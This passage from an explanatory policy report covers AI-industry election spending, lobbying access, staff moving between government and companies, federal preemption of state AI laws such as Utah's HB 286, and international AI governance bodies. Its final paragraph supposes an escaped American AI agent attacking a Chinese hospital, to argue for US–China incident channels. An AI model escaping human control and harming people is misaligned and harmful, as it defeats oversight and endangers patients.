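The networks had some early successes. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation. An affiliate spent over $8 million against him, and he lost his race for Congress. In a Montana primary, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after another affiliate spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

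The spending then slowed. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Most of the Republicans they backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

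None of these results measures the money's influence well. Republicans generally did badly in November, and advertising alone rarely produces a 30-point margin. The spending may have more effect on legislators who saw what happened to Bores and decided not to propose a bill, which no election result would show.

#### Access to officials

Lobbying can also work through personal access. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spent months lobbying the Trump administration, which agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell a powerful AI chip to approved Chinese customers.

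In another case, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The transfer could reflect improper influence or an ordinary referral to prosecutors. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating.

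A similar conflict of interest has arisen over brain implants. In February 2025, while Elon Musk was leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, the FDA dismissed about 20 people from the office that reviews neurological devices. Reuters reported that several of them had worked on Neuralink's applications. The FDA soon asked some of the dismissed staff to return. There is no evidence that Musk singled them out, but nobody should be able to influence the jobs of officials who review his company.

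#### People who change jobs

The Carnegie report on SB 53, by Singer, Ziosi and others, names the contributors who have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report that preceded SB 53, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan at the White House, is now at OpenAI. Michael Chen went from the University of Oxford to Cal OES.

These moves do not show that anyone's earlier advice was biased, and Chen's move brings expertise to an office that needs it. But officials who hope for a job at a company may go easy on it. A common remedy is a cooling-off period, during which former officials cannot work for companies they supervised.

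This remedy could worsen the shortage of AI testers, because many of them join the government for a short "tour of duty" and expect to return to industry. A government could keep paying them while they wait to return. If 30 people a year left the UK institute and each received six months of its highest ordinary salary, the cost would be about £2.2 million, or 3% of its budget. That seems a fair price for making testers less afraid of offending a future employer.

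Regulators can also hear regularly from people with no stake in the companies. The AI Act provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society groups. Applications closed in September 2025, but Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* complains of slow progress in setting up the forum.

Limiting election money is harder in the United States because the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision protects independent spending. Congress could still require every group that pays for political advertising to name its donors. Both AI networks have received or spent money that the public cannot trace to its original source.

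### Washington against the states

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. US states have written most of the country's binding rules for frontier AI, so a broad preemption clause could remove those rules before Congress had replaced them. The dispute has moved through several stages:

| Date | What happened | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| **July 2025** | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | States stayed free to legislate |
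| **December 2025** | President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds | No law fell automatically, but states faced lawsuits and lost money |
| **February 2026** | The White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that an AI bill was "unfixable" | The bill failed |
| **July 2026** | The original FRONTIER Act proposed barring states from imposing some new duties on AI developers | None unless Congress passes it |
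| **November 2026** | Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive | None unless Congress passes it |

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued throughout the dispute that a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group also disputes a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal regulation overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

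Legal pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling, however. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge decided the case.

#### What happened to Utah's bill

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored Utah's HB 286, which would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. Those that ran popular chatbots would also have had to publish plans to protect children. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent, but it failed in the state Senate after the White House letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a June primary and plans to reintroduce the bill.

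The wording of the FRONTIER Act would decide how much of such a bill could take effect. The original clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would therefore block Utah's requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Utah could still require child protection plans, because the federal bill makes an exception for protecting minors. Whistleblowers could probably still sue, since that right is outside the areas the clause covers. Under floor preemption, Utah could keep any part that protected people better than the federal law did.

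#### One national rule or many

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one consistent standard across all 50 states. At a debate on 1 December, he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do it. He also warned that compliance costs fall most heavily on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

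The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, few of which concern frontier models.

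The argument is strong where two laws contradict each other, because no company can obey both. It is much weaker for the similar frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, because the few large companies those laws mainly affect could meet the strictest deadline everywhere.

A better argument for one national rule is that Congress represents voters in every state. If developers instead apply California's rules everywhere, California's legislators in effect decide for Texans, who cannot vote them out.

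Fiefia replies that states act because Congress has not, and that they can test different approaches for Congress to learn from. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the freeze.

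Their experience supports him on timing. A freeze in 2025 would have prevented SB 53, which set the first enforceable rules for frontier AI in the United States and, by failing to cover the Hugging Face attack, showed legislators elsewhere what to fix.

Floor preemption keeps this advantage, but someone has to decide which law is "more protective". Suppose federal law required a full incident report within 48 hours, while a state required a short notice within 24 hours and the full report after 15 days. The state would get an earlier warning but less information in the first week. Congress could avoid the comparison by making companies obey both laws unless that was impossible. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, favours a similar approach, in which a strong federal law preempts state laws only when they directly conflict with it.

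Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, Obernolte, has not agreed to her changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. None of the three speakers at the December debate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### Beyond national borders

A company that dislikes a country's rules may be able to work somewhere else. In Australia, a company can begin many device trials once an ethics committee approves them, without the national regulator reviewing the evidence. Synchron, an American BCI company, first tested its implant on people in Melbourne in 2019, two years before the FDA allowed it to begin a US trial of a permanent implant. Synchron may have started there because Australian researchers had helped to invent the device, rather than to avoid the FDA.

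Regulators can limit the advantage of moving abroad by setting conditions on the trial data they accept. The FDA generally accepts data from foreign device trials only if the trials followed good clinical practice, including ethics review and informed consent. A company that ran trials abroad without such protections would struggle to use the results to sell its implant in the United States.

AI developers can avoid a country's rules without moving their staff. Some Chinese developers used restricted American chips by renting computing power from data centres outside China, until the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. Rules on market access are harder to avoid because they apply regardless of where the developer trained its model. The EU relies on such rules, but they do not prevent dangerous training or internal use outside the EU.

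The EU also faces political pressure over enforcement. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

#### Competition with China

Officials and companies often argue that strict rules would let China win. The argument affects even the bodies that test for danger. The NIST presentation justifies CAISI's larger budget partly by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". In 2025 seven Chinese government bodies published a plan for major advances in BCIs by 2027 and a globally competitive industry by 2030.

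The concern about falling behind China is reasonable for frontier AI because the most capable models have military uses. But it justifies resisting only rules that cause serious delay. A company can report an incident or admit an inspector without months of delay, and China's registration rule has not stopped its developers from competing. The US government has not treated competition with China as decisive. By May 2026, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

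The argument is weaker for medical implants. An American patient loses little if a Shanghai company sells the first successful device, and may benefit from it. A rushed implant that injured people could set back the whole field.

#### What international bodies can enforce

*Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that a 600-page book on the architectures of global AI governance never mentions an architect. Several governments and institutions are trying to fill that role, but none of them can compel a developer to do anything:

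| | What it does | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| **UN scientific panel on AI** | 40 experts publish an annual summary of the evidence | Nothing, and it may not prescribe policy |
| **UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** | Governments and others discuss AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Nothing |
| **Monitoring body proposed by Finland and Norway** | It would monitor AI safety internationally | Nothing yet, since it does not exist |
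| **US and Chinese talks** | The two governments discuss risks and incidents | Nothing beyond what each chooses to do |

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The panel could still ease the information half of Collingridge's dilemma, especially for countries that cannot afford a testing institute. But the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, so the panel may get little help from the government with the most influence over developers.

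Twenty other countries have signed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative, and the EU backs it, according to Uuk. The United States opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation.

Supporters of an international AI agency often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors could not track model weights in the same way, because files are easy to copy, but they could count advanced chips and inspect large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide.

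Enforcement would be harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency built on the same model could expose a violation by either country but could not punish it.

Agreement between those two governments would therefore matter most. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what these would be. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

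A channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other could be useful even if neither can enforce anything. If an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. Limits on training would require a way for each government to check that the other was complying, and neither has publicly agreed to inspections.
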